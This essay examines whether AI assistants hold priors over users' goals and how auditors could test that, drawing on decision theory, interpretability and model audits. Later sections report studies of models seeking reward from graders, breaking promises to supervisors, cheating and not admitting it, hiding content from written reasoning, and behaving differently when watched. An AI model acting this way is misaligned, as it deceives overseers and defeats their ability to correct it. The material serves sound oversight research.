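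The structural realist rejects the rescaled prior because no single conversion rule produces it. Zynda's rule turns every 0.5 into 5.5, whichever goal the 0.5 belongs to. But turning the unsure assistant into the confident one changes a prior of 0.5 into 0.99 for "cheap" and 0.01 for "fast", and a value of 10 into 5.05 for "cheap" and 500 for "fast". According to Elliott, expected utility theory treats credence and utility as independent causes of preference, so any credences should be able to combine with any utilities. On this view, the two assistants have different credences and different utilities that happen to produce the same choices.

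The squared version adds a third cause, an attitude to risk, which ordinary expected utility theory does not include. Elliott allows another reading, in which the squaring and the square root are two parts of a more detailed account of one belief. The 0.64 would then represent only part of what the 0.8 represented.

Zynda suggested that realists might count as real only what all the rewritten versions share, and took this to be the ranking of things by how confident the agent is of them. The rescaled versions don't share even that ranking, since they turn two equal credences into 0.99 and 0.01.

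### Objections to defining belief by preference

A description can fit a system's behaviour without being true of the system. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes suffers a blow to the head and acquires all of Moriarty's credences and utilities, but keeps his own preferences. Holmes now values endangering Irene Adler and thinks that one plan would very probably do so, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A theorem that derives beliefs from preferences will assign him the beliefs he had before the blow.

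A constructivist could reply that such a case is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg object that if this is an empirical claim about how belief and preference go together, it conflicts with the evidence that people often don't maximise expected utility. Many of us would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could save the theory by including the pleasure of a bargain in the utilities, but if we treat every bias and impulse this way, utility becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out".

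The constructivist could instead make the claim true by definition. Meacham and Weisberg reply that we would then have no reason to think that "belief" in the new sense is what we use to explain and criticise people's behaviour. The advice to maximise expected utility would also become empty, because anyone with beliefs and utilities in this sense would already be following it.

The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek object that someone could have beliefs without any preferences. They imagine a Zen monk who looks out over a valley, confident of what lies on the other side but indifferent to everything that might happen. A language model that has learned only to predict text is similar in some ways. It gives a probability to each possible next word but has no obvious preferences about the world, so defining credence by preference would leave it with no credences.

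These objections are weaker for networks in one respect. We already have good reasons to think that people have beliefs, so a definition that misdescribes those beliefs has failed. For a network, a constructivist can offer "prior" as a useful shorthand without contradicting anything we already know. However, a shorthand isn't enough for the safety argument for uncertain assistants, which depends on an assistant accepting correction *because* it is uncertain. If its uncertainty is only a summary of when it asks questions and accepts correction, that uncertainty can't also be the reason it accepts correction.

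### What each view requires of a network

A constructivist can say that a network without a represented prior still has one, but only relative to a choice of utilities. A prior of 0.5 with equal stakes and a prior of 0.99 with very unequal stakes can both be correct for the same network, just as 20°C and 68°F are both correct for the same temperature. It would then be a mistake to call the network undecided about what users want, because the only thing fixed is what all the correct pairings of prior and utilities share, which is the weight each goal carries in the network's choices.

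For a realist, a network must represent a prior to have one, but it doesn't have to store the number 0.5. Elliott suggests that credences in people are probably patterns of connections between neurons, which we identify by how they normally relate to evidence and behaviour. The equivalent in a network would be a pattern in the weights or activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) that plays the same role. The pattern could encode a probability p as 9p + 1, or in a much stranger format.

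### World models that capable agents must have

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's abilities can guarantee something about what it has learned. Their agents receive a goal as an instruction, such as reaching one state of the environment and then another. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps of this kind it contains. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Then we can use its policy to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

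√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of depth 51 and 0.02 for goals of depth 1,001.

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed. For example, we could tell it to press an unreliable button many times and aim for either at most k working presses or more than k. A competent agent aims for whichever is more likely, so the value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often the button works. Differences in stakes don't affect the inference, because the investigator sets the goals and success under either option counts the same.

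The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and can see the current state. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the proof's assumption about competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

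This result is hard to apply to human goals because it requires that the agent can see the current state, and what the user wants is hidden. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an equally flexible agent would have to learn about hidden variables. We could treat users' words as part of the environment and ask an assistant to aim for more than k mentions of price in the next 50 conversations. That would reveal how often it expects users to mention price, but we would still need a model of how users' goals affect what they say.

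A second theorem shows that the policy of an agent that only has to achieve immediate outcomes reveals nothing about these probabilities, even if the policy is optimal. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant that can only give the best single reply.

Richens and colleagues also say they have proved only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. They recover the environment's true probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs. They can recover the agent's own model by assuming that the agent acts almost optimally according to that model, but this assumes that the agent has one.

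### Belief states in activations

Researchers can also look for beliefs in the activations directly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on symbols from sources whose hidden workings they knew. One of their illustrations is a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who knows the cycle but not the starting point has to infer the source's position from the digits:

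| Digits so far | Belief about what comes next in the cycle | Forecast that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Equally likely to be the 0, the 1 or the random digit | 50% |
| 1, 0 | Equally likely to be the 0 or the 1 | 50% |
| 0, 1 | Certain to be the random digit | 50% |

The three beliefs differ, but the forecasts are the same. The belief in the first row is the observer's prior over the hidden position.

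For each input, Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal observer's belief, then used linear regression to predict it from the transformer's activations. For one source, which had three hidden states, the ideal beliefs formed a fractal when plotted. The same fractal appeared in a two-dimensional slice of the transformer's 64-dimensional activations.

Several checks suggest that the regression didn't create this pattern. The pattern emerged gradually as the transformer learned, and it persisted when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which input. This is stronger evidence than Mikulik and colleagues' finding that a network's memory matches a Bayesian's, because their flexible translator could also match an untrained network's memory.

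Another source led to 36 possible beliefs, many of which gave the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between the beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the transformer's internal states, while distances between the forecasts accounted for 31%. So the network encodes differences between beliefs that don't affect its next forecast. Shai and colleagues found these differences when they combined all the layers, but not in the last layer alone.

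A regression can show that a belief is readable from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) describes a causal test in which researchers replace a model's activations with those that correspond to a chosen belief, then measure how far the model's predictions are from those the belief implies.

Such edits can have side effects. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that language models' beliefs about the mean and spread of a distribution lie on smooth curved surfaces in activation space. Pushing the activations in a straight line can move them off the surface and change things the researchers meant to keep constant. Edits that followed the surface caused less unintended change.

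### What models do with users' goals

None of these experiments involves a choice on someone's behalf. Evidence from assistants suggests that a network can represent what a user wants without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) found that language models represent what a user intends to communicate more reliably than they act on it. The researchers wrote each prompt with a particular intention, so they knew what it was. Su and Cardie similarly found that models recognise ambiguous questions but answer them anyway.

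*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs affect its recommendations. For each of four features, the researchers averaged the model's internal states over the 500 examples with the strongest beliefs in one direction, positive or negative. They then used these averages to change the model's internal state while it was making a recommendation. The recommendations of the model with Bayesian fine-tuning partly followed the new belief. A comparison model, OracleLM, was less sensitive to the change.

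Only large interventions changed the recommendations. The paper suggests this is because a model may gather all the evidence at once when it has to answer, rather than update a running belief after each piece. Both methods give the same posterior, but gathering the evidence at the end leaves no intermediate belief to edit. A realist looking for a prior in such a network might find only a posterior.

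### Finding an algorithm in any network

Experiments like these need a map from activations to the quantities in a proposed explanation, such as the probability of "cheap". With a flexible enough map, an investigator can find almost anything. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a standard test called an *interchange intervention*. The investigator runs a network on two inputs and uses the map to find the part of its internal state that is supposed to hold a variable. The investigator then copies that part from one run into the other and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

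Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task passes this test on any network that performs the task. The theorem has some further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
- Every layer of the network preserves all the information in the input.
- Every possible output can result from some setting of each layer.
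- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers.

They argue that these conditions are reasonable for most networks in use.

Their experiments show that investigators can find such maps in practice. In one task, a language model must answer "Juana" after reading that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone. The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, this algorithm passed the test perfectly on untrained language models with random weights. With linear maps, it came close to passing only on a fully trained model.

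If a booking network meets the theorem's conditions, it could count as starting from a prior of 0.5 under one flexible map and 0.99 under another, since calculations from both priors produce the bookings it makes. The interchange test would then be no better than behaviour at distinguishing the unsure assistant from the confident one.

Investigators can use only linear maps, as Shai and colleagues did, but this assumes that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks do store information this way. Sutter and colleagues see growing evidence for non-linear storage and conclude that nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map to allow.

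A better safeguard is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it. The map in the theorem's proof relies on perfect information about the network and its hidden states, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a map can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. So if a map fitted on ordinary bookings still gives the right results with new messages and new penalties for asking, that is evidence about the network.

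### Changing the probability but not the values

To count as a prior over goals, the variable must also represent how probable each goal is, not how much is at stake. As we have seen, editing a state and watching the bookings can't show which of the two it represents. The assistant's forecasts can help, because what a user is likely to say depends on what the user wants, not on how much the right booking matters.

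Suppose again that 80% of users who want the cheap ticket mention price, compared with 20% of the others. If the assistant's probability for "cheap" is p, it should forecast a mention of price with probability 0.2 + 0.6p. We can now compare three edits, all made before the user has given any hint:

| Edit | Forecast that the user will mention price | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Ask |
| Raise the probability of "cheap" from 0.5 to 0.9 | 74% | Book cheap |
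| Multiply the stakes under "cheap" by nine | 50% | Book cheap |
| Multiply a stored product of the two by nine | 50% | Book cheap |

Only the edit to the probability changes both the forecast and the choice, but other states could also affect both. One that represented the topic of price, for example, might lead the network to expect talk of money and to favour cheap tickets. A more demanding test is to raise the edited state gradually. If that state holds the probability and the stakes are equal, the assistant should stop asking at p = 0.7, when its forecast reaches 62%. If we then reduce the penalty for asking from 3 to 1, it should stop at p = 0.9, when the forecast reaches 74%. A state that represents only the topic of price would be unlikely to match both predictions.

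If the stakes are unequal, the assistant will stop asking at some other forecast. We can calculate the ratio of the stakes from that forecast and check the result by repeating the test with a different penalty.

The test also depends on the network's forecast of what each kind of user will say. We could measure this by editing the network's state so that it represents the user's goal as certainly "cheap", and then as certainly "fast". If the network forecasts a mention of price with probabilities of 80% and 20%, respectively, its unedited forecast of 50% is halfway between them, so its prior on "cheap" is 0.5. This assumes the edits change the represented goal, and not just the forecast of what the user will say.

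We also need to check that the edit leaves the network's values unchanged. We could tell the assistant that one user wants the cheap ticket, another wants the fast one, and it can make only one booking. Neither goal is in doubt, so changing the probability of "cheap" shouldn't affect the choice, but changing the stakes should. This check assumes that the assistant values each user's booking as it would if it served that user alone.

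Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a change in its world model comes close to assuming that it has one. Stating the expected numbers in advance reduces this risk, since a network without a separate probability will probably fail to produce them.

### If the network stores only the product

A network can make every booking correctly without storing a probability. Suppose it keeps one number for each goal, starting at 5 for "cheap" and 5 for "fast". It scores each booking at the number for that goal, and asking at 0.7 times their sum. With no hint, asking scores 7 and each booking scores 5, so it asks. When a user mentions price, it multiplies the "cheap" number by 0.8 and the "fast" number by 0.2, which gives 4 and 1. Asking now scores 3.5, less than the 4 for the cheap ticket, so it books the cheap ticket.

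This network responds to evidence exactly as a Bayesian does. We could describe its starting 5 for "cheap" as a probability of 0.5 times a value of 10, or as 0.99 times 5.05, but the network never performs either multiplication. If we edit that 5 to 45, it will book the cheap ticket without asking. No further fact determines whether the edit raised the network's probability that the user wants the cheap ticket or the value it assigns to satisfying users who do.

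Elliott's structural realist requires credence and utility to be independent causes. The network fails this condition because it has no credence that we could combine with a different utility. A realist should therefore say it has no prior over goals. A constructivist can still say it has one, but only in the sense that covers the whole class of decompositions. They disagree about whether to use the word "prior" here, but neither thinks a more careful search would find a single number.

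A network trained on rewards doesn't need to separate the two factors, even if its training is very varied, because its reward depends only on what it chooses. If it learns that most customers are students, it can scale up its number for "cheap". If it learns that this user has to reach a hospital before visiting hours end, it can scale up its number for "fast". The first fact is about what users want, and the second also affects how much the right ticket matters, but the network can handle both in the same way.

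Unlike choosing an action, forecasting what users will say requires probabilities that are separate from the stakes. Language models learn to make such forecasts, and representing something like a distribution over what people want would help them do so. But their choices might not depend on that distribution, because a network could forecast from one set of internal states and choose from another, much as Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero has separate outputs for predicting goals and choosing actions.

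A network could have one mechanism for forecasting what users want and another, unconnected one for choosing what to book. It might forecast that most users want the fast ticket and still book the cheap one. An investigator could divide the numbers behind its choices by the probabilities behind its forecasts and call the results its stakes. But editing the forecasts would not change its bookings, so those probabilities would not be the prior it acts on.

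## What can an audit establish about a model's uncertainty over goals?

An audit looks for worrying behaviour in a model before its developer releases it. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) distinguishes auditing from monitoring a model while it runs and from investigating incidents afterwards. A developer might tell an auditor that a booking model "is unsure what users want" and "defers because it is unsure". The first claim attributes a belief to the model, and the second adds that this belief causes the model to defer by asking questions.

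Developers already publish claims about their models' internal states. According to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports signs that the model was aware of its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers in training. The card reports these signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. That evidence came from the model's internal activity, but many auditors see only what a model says and does.

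### Comparing what a model says with what it chooses

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considers a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be too sure of its diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient, and a developer would fix these problems differently. The researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient has a condition. They ask for a decision about the same patient in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence it. They then check whether any roughly rational agent could hold the stated probabilities and make those decisions.

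A roughly rational agent, in their definition, chooses each action a with some probability q(a), and sets these probabilities to maximise

Σ q(a) · EU(a) − C(q)

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility given the agent's belief, and C is a penalty that allows for noise or for a reluctance to depart from habit. An agent of this kind takes better actions more often but need not always take the best one.

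In this formula, evidence affects the agent's choice only through its belief, so once we know the belief, we can't learn anything more from the choice about whether the patient is ill. If the choice still helps us predict illness once we know the agent's stated probability, the agent knows more than it said. We can call this the *sufficiency test*, because it checks whether the stated probability is a sufficient summary of what the agent knows.

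Suppose the booking assistant says "50%" when asked how likely each of 1,000 users is to want the cheap ticket, and then acts as follows:

| Choice | Users | Of whom want the cheap ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Book the cheap ticket | 200 | 160 |
| Ask | 600 | 300 |
| Book the fast ticket | 200 | 40 |

Half of the users want the cheap ticket, so the stated 50% is accurate on average. But 80% of the assistant's bookings are right, which would be impossible if that 50% probability were its only information. This holds regardless of the reward for a right booking or the penalty for asking.

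The *monotonicity test* examines how an assistant's choices change as its stated probability rises. The difference in expected utility between two actions is a linear function of the probability. Suppose an assistant asks the user when it states 20% or 80%, but books the cheap ticket when it states 50%. No utilities can explain this pattern, because the advantage of booking over asking at 50% is the average of its advantages at 20% and 80%, and that average can't be positive if both are negative.

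Real models' choices are noisy, so Yamin and colleagues sort the stated probabilities into five groups and record how often the model takes each action in each group. They then search for utilities under which the choices move steadily towards actions that are relatively better if the condition is present, as the stated probability of the condition rises. The model fails the test if no such utilities exist.

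The utilities in both tests may depend on the action and the truth, but not on the evidence. Without this restriction, every model would pass, because any policy is optimal under some trivial utility.

Yamin and colleagues prove that an auditor who sees only stated beliefs, choices and outcomes, and assumes nothing about utility, can't test for anything beyond the two conditions. If a model's data satisfy both exactly, then some roughly rational agent (with a slightly looser condition on C) sincerely holds the stated probabilities and would produce the same data. So a pass means only that the auditor has failed to refute the model's report. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

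### How language models did

The study used four diagnostic tasks. Two drew on records of patients with heart disease or diabetes, and two on a paediatric expert's statistical models of feverish or crying children. The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at its minimal and high reasoning settings) on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. Each language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

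All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability, with and without the language model's decision as an extra input. Including the decision reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama, but only by 5–6% for the other language models. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for fever, at 2%.

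On the monotonicity test, nine combinations clearly passed and one, Llama on fever, clearly failed. For the other six, the data were consistent with choices that never moved in the wrong direction, but didn't establish that they moved in the right one. The strongest models' stated probabilities are therefore a useful but incomplete guide to their decisions.

Some failures of sufficiency may be innocent. For example, a model that reports its probabilities to the nearest 10% but acts on the unrounded figures would fail, because its choices would reveal whether the unrounded figure was above or below the reported one. An auditor should therefore consider the size of a failure before concluding that a model is hiding something.

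The study also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. The probability of heart disease should equal the average of its probabilities if some further fact is true and if it is false, weighted by how likely each case is. The language models usually broke this rule by much more than an ordinary statistical model did, including some that had done well on the tests involving decisions. An auditor who asks a model for its prior may therefore get one that does not lead, by Bayes' rule, to the probabilities the model states after seeing evidence.

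A more serious limitation is that the tests can't detect a distortion that keeps the stated probabilities in the same order. With two possible states, the monotonicity test uses only that order, and replacing the probabilities with other distinct numbers doesn't change how much information they carry. The unsure booking assistant gives "cheap" a probability of 20% after a message that doesn't mention price, 50% before any message and 80% after a message that does. The assistant that started at 99% gives 96%, 99% and 99.7% in the same situations. A model that books the fast ticket in the first situation, asks in the second and books the cheap ticket in the third would pass both tests whichever set of numbers it stated.

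Yamin and colleagues are concerned about fine-tuning that makes a model state systematically distorted probabilities, but their tests would miss many such distortions. Checking accuracy would help, since only 20% of the users whom the second model called 96% likely to want the cheap ticket would want it. Even then, the auditor wouldn't know whether the model had misreported its belief or held a mistaken one.

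### When nobody has recorded the goal

Users' goals usually aren't recorded the way patients' diagnoses are. The monotonicity test doesn't need such a record, because it uses only the model's stated probabilities and its choices. An auditor could have a booking model estimate how likely each user is to want the cheap ticket, then check that as this probability rises, the model goes from booking the fast ticket, to asking the user, to booking the cheap one. The sufficiency test does need a record of what each user wanted.

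Simulated users with assigned goals provide such a record, but the result then applies to the mix of goals and the ways of writing that the auditor invented. If the auditor instead asks real users afterwards what they wanted, the assistant's choice may influence their answers. Suppose half of the users want the cheap ticket and half want the fast one, and an assistant states 50% for everyone and chooses by tossing a coin. Afterwards, a fifth of those who got the wrong ticket say that it was the one they wanted, out of politeness or because they have got used to it. Then 60% of users with a cheap booking will say they wanted the cheap ticket, compared with 40% of users with a fast booking. The assistant will fail the sufficiency test, which would suggest that its choices used information beyond the stated 50%, although it chose at random.

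Auditors can avoid this by asking for the goal before the assistant acts. They would still be recording what people say they want.

The rule that utility can't depend on the evidence also matters more here than in medicine, where it is harmless because a heart trace is valued only for what it reveals about the patient. The evidence about a goal is usually the user's own words, and a model trained to follow instructions may value doing what those words say. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour can't separate preferences that follow the evidence from beliefs based on it, and they choose to count both as belief. That is reasonable for predicting decisions, but it means the framework can't show whether a model defers because it is unsure or because it values following instructions.

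A model that asks a question every time would pass the audit regardless of the probabilities it stated. Its choices never vary, so they contain no information about the goal and can't move in the wrong direction as the stated probability rises. Auditors therefore have to include requests on which the model stops asking, such as ones with strong hints or a high penalty for questions.

### From the audit to deployment

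Predicting what a model will do after release is also hard, even if the auditor doesn't try to identify its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, under generous assumptions. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility function, that the agent always does what is best according to its internal model of the world, and that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it.

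The paper's example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients fall into five equally common types. Neither the system nor the observer can see a patient's type, but both can see blood pressure.

| Type | Blood pressure | Outcome with A | Outcome with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Higher | Bad | Good |
| 2 | Lower | Bad | Good |
| 3 | Lower | Good | Bad |
| 4 | Higher | Good | Good |
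| 5 | Lower | Bad | Bad |

B works for three types and A for two, so the system prefers B. Now suppose it has to treat people who also take another drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the higher level. Which treatment will it prefer?

Nothing has changed for types 1 and 4. B works for both and A for only one, which gives B an advantage of 0.2, or one patient in five. But nobody has seen how the other three types respond when their blood pressure is higher. A might work for all of them and B for none, or the reverse, so they could add anything from −0.6 to +0.6 to B's advantage. B's total advantage could therefore be between −0.4 and +0.8, which means A's advantage over B could be as low as −0.8.

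Since the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues describe two internal models that fit all the observations. In one, B works for 80% of these patients and A for 20%, and in the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%.

If the system is only roughly right about its original setting, the limits of −0.4 and −0.8 widen, to −0.55 and −0.88 in one version of the example. Not knowing the utility function can be worse. If the system cares about its own notion of health, and the observer knows nothing about how that notion relates to the recorded outcomes, the observed behaviour puts no limits on the system's preference. If the system's notion agrees with at least 90% of the recorded good outcomes, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. The auditor of a trained network has a similar problem, because the network may have come to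 value something other than the rewards in its training records.

Watching the system in several settings narrows the range of beliefs it might hold. But an observer can't infer some beliefs from any behaviour in the original setting. For example, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never conclude from such behaviour that an agent believes its decisions are unfair, if fairness is defined by comparing each person's outcome with the one they would have had if they belonged to another group.

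The booking assistant could surprise an auditor in the same way. Suppose users in the audit write freely, and those who want the cheap ticket are four times as likely as the others to mention price. The assistant books the cheap ticket when a user mentions price and asks when it has no evidence either way. After release, an employer gives its staff a form with a compulsory box for their budget, so every request mentions price. Two assistants that behaved identically in the audit could now behave differently. One has learned that a mention of price means the user wants the cheap ticket, so it books that ticket for everyone. The other takes into account that the form requires the mention, so its probability that the user wants the cheap ticket stays at 0.5 and it asks.

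An auditor who knows about a particular form of request can test it. Otherwise, a finding that the assistant asks for clarification when it should applies only to the forms of request that the audit included.

### Teaching a model what others want

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to measure *reward-seeking*, which means doing what one believes the grader rewards, by changing a model's beliefs and observing what happens to its choices. A reward-seeking model and one whose goal is to serve its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards good service.

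An auditor could explain a model's deference in three ways. The model might ask questions because it is unsure, because it values asking, or because it believes that graders reward questions. In the last case, it might stop asking when it thought nobody was grading it.

A model's choices reflect both its beliefs and its utilities. If an experimenter can change one belief without changing anything else, the resulting change in behaviour shows what the model's utilities depend on. Højmark and colleagues do this by training a model further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that describe what someone wants. The documents never show an AI acting on this information, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

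The same information could have gone in the prompt, but a model might not believe an odd claim it reads there, or might recognise the situation as a test. Reported examples include models that noticed a preference attributed to the grader, took it for a trap and did the opposite.

Changing a single belief turned out to be misleading. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style and concluded that the leadership must want it as well. The researchers therefore teach opposed pairs of beliefs. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style X and users want style Y, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

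(rate of X when the grader wants X and users want Y) − (rate of X when the grader wants Y and users want X)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it identified the right target for two versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its preference less firmly.

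They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but needed the tool to finish the job. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the job finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it had learned the grader rewarded.

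An auditor could use the same design to study deference. With the payoffs from the original booking example, the three explanations predict different behaviour after training on different documents:

| What the documents teach | Model that asks because it is unsure | Model that values asking | Model that wants good grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are evenly split | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Nearly all users want the cheap ticket | Books cheap | Asks | Asks |
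| Nearly all users want the fast ticket | Books fast | Asks | Asks |
| Graders penalise questions but users welcome them | Asks | Asks | Books |

The last column assumes that the model believes graders reward questions unless the documents contradict this. The first row could also identify the assistant that starts out 99% sure, since it would book the fast ticket if it came to believe that users were evenly split.

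These predictions depend on the model learning the figures accurately and on the documents changing nothing else, which is hard to ensure. An article about how many travellers want cheap tickets may also suggest that saving money matters more than arriving early. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find a reliable recipe, and their models sometimes failed to recall the new facts during tasks. If a model keeps asking after reading the documents, the auditor may not know whether it prefers to ask regardless of the figures or has not learned them. A change in behaviour is easier to interpret, but the extra training produces a new model that may differ from the original in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues also warn that more capable models might detect that their beliefs have been altered.

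### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A booking model might write that it can't tell whether the user cares more about price or speed, and that it should ask. Such a statement doesn't necessarily show how uncertain the model is about the user's goals.

The evidence on whether auditors can rely on such text has become less encouraging. OpenAI had found earlier that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote, even when told they were being monitored. But in December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

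凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the AISI study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working, and that the best model AISI had tested before could do this only for six-minute problems. Deciding whether to pick one of two tickets or ask the user first is far easier than solving either kind of problem, so a transcript that never mentions the user's possible goals doesn't show that the model ignored them.

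Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly telling the models what to leave out. Its report has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, so the results are evidence that they can conceal content, not that they habitually do. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

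Asking the model directly may not reveal its uncertainty over goals. Every model that AISI tested for cheating on tasks attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and they often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues similarly found that, on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

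An auditor can still turn reasoning that does mention uncertainty into a prediction. If a model writes that it is asking because the user seems equally likely to care about price or speed, a strong hint that price matters more should stop it from asking. If it then writes that the user clearly wants the cheap ticket but asks anyway, its uncertainty was not the reason for the question, or at least not the only one.

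### Which claims need which evidence

Behaviour can support a claim about when a model defers, if the claim states the conditions it covers. Suppose an auditor draws 300 requests at random from a defined set that contains no hints, and the model asks a question every time. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the model asks on at least 99% of requests from that set, because a model with a lower rate would have had less than a 5% chance of asking all 300 times. The claim should also specify what instructions the model had and whether it could tell it was being tested. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether someone is monitoring them.

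An auditor also needs a utility scale to judge how sure a model is or whether it asks questions often enough. The auditor has to state how much a correct booking matters under each goal and how bad it is to ask a question, and should report how the conclusion changes under other reasonable values. Claims about causes generally need evidence from inside the model.

| Claim | What the auditor needs |
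|---|---|
| It asks at least 99% of the time when a request contains no hint | A random sample of such requests |
| It asks less often as hints get stronger | Requests that differ only in their hints |
| Its stated probabilities are consistent with its choices | Separate questions about beliefs and choices, and users whose goals are on record |
| Its prior on "cheap" is between 0.3 and 0.7 | A declared utility scale |
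| It asks too rarely | A declared utility scale and the true frequency of each goal |
| The new version is less sure than the old one | An assumption that the stakes under each goal are the same for both |
| It defers because it is unsure | An internal state that represents the probability of each goal, and edits to that state that change when it asks |

Teaching a model new beliefs partly supports the last claim. It can show that the model's deference depends on what it has learned about users, but not which internal state is responsible or whether that state represents probability separately from the stakes.

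According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model internally represents training tasks differently depending on how easy they are to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. A developer who says a model defers because it is unsure could run a similar experiment on the model's representation of what the user wants.
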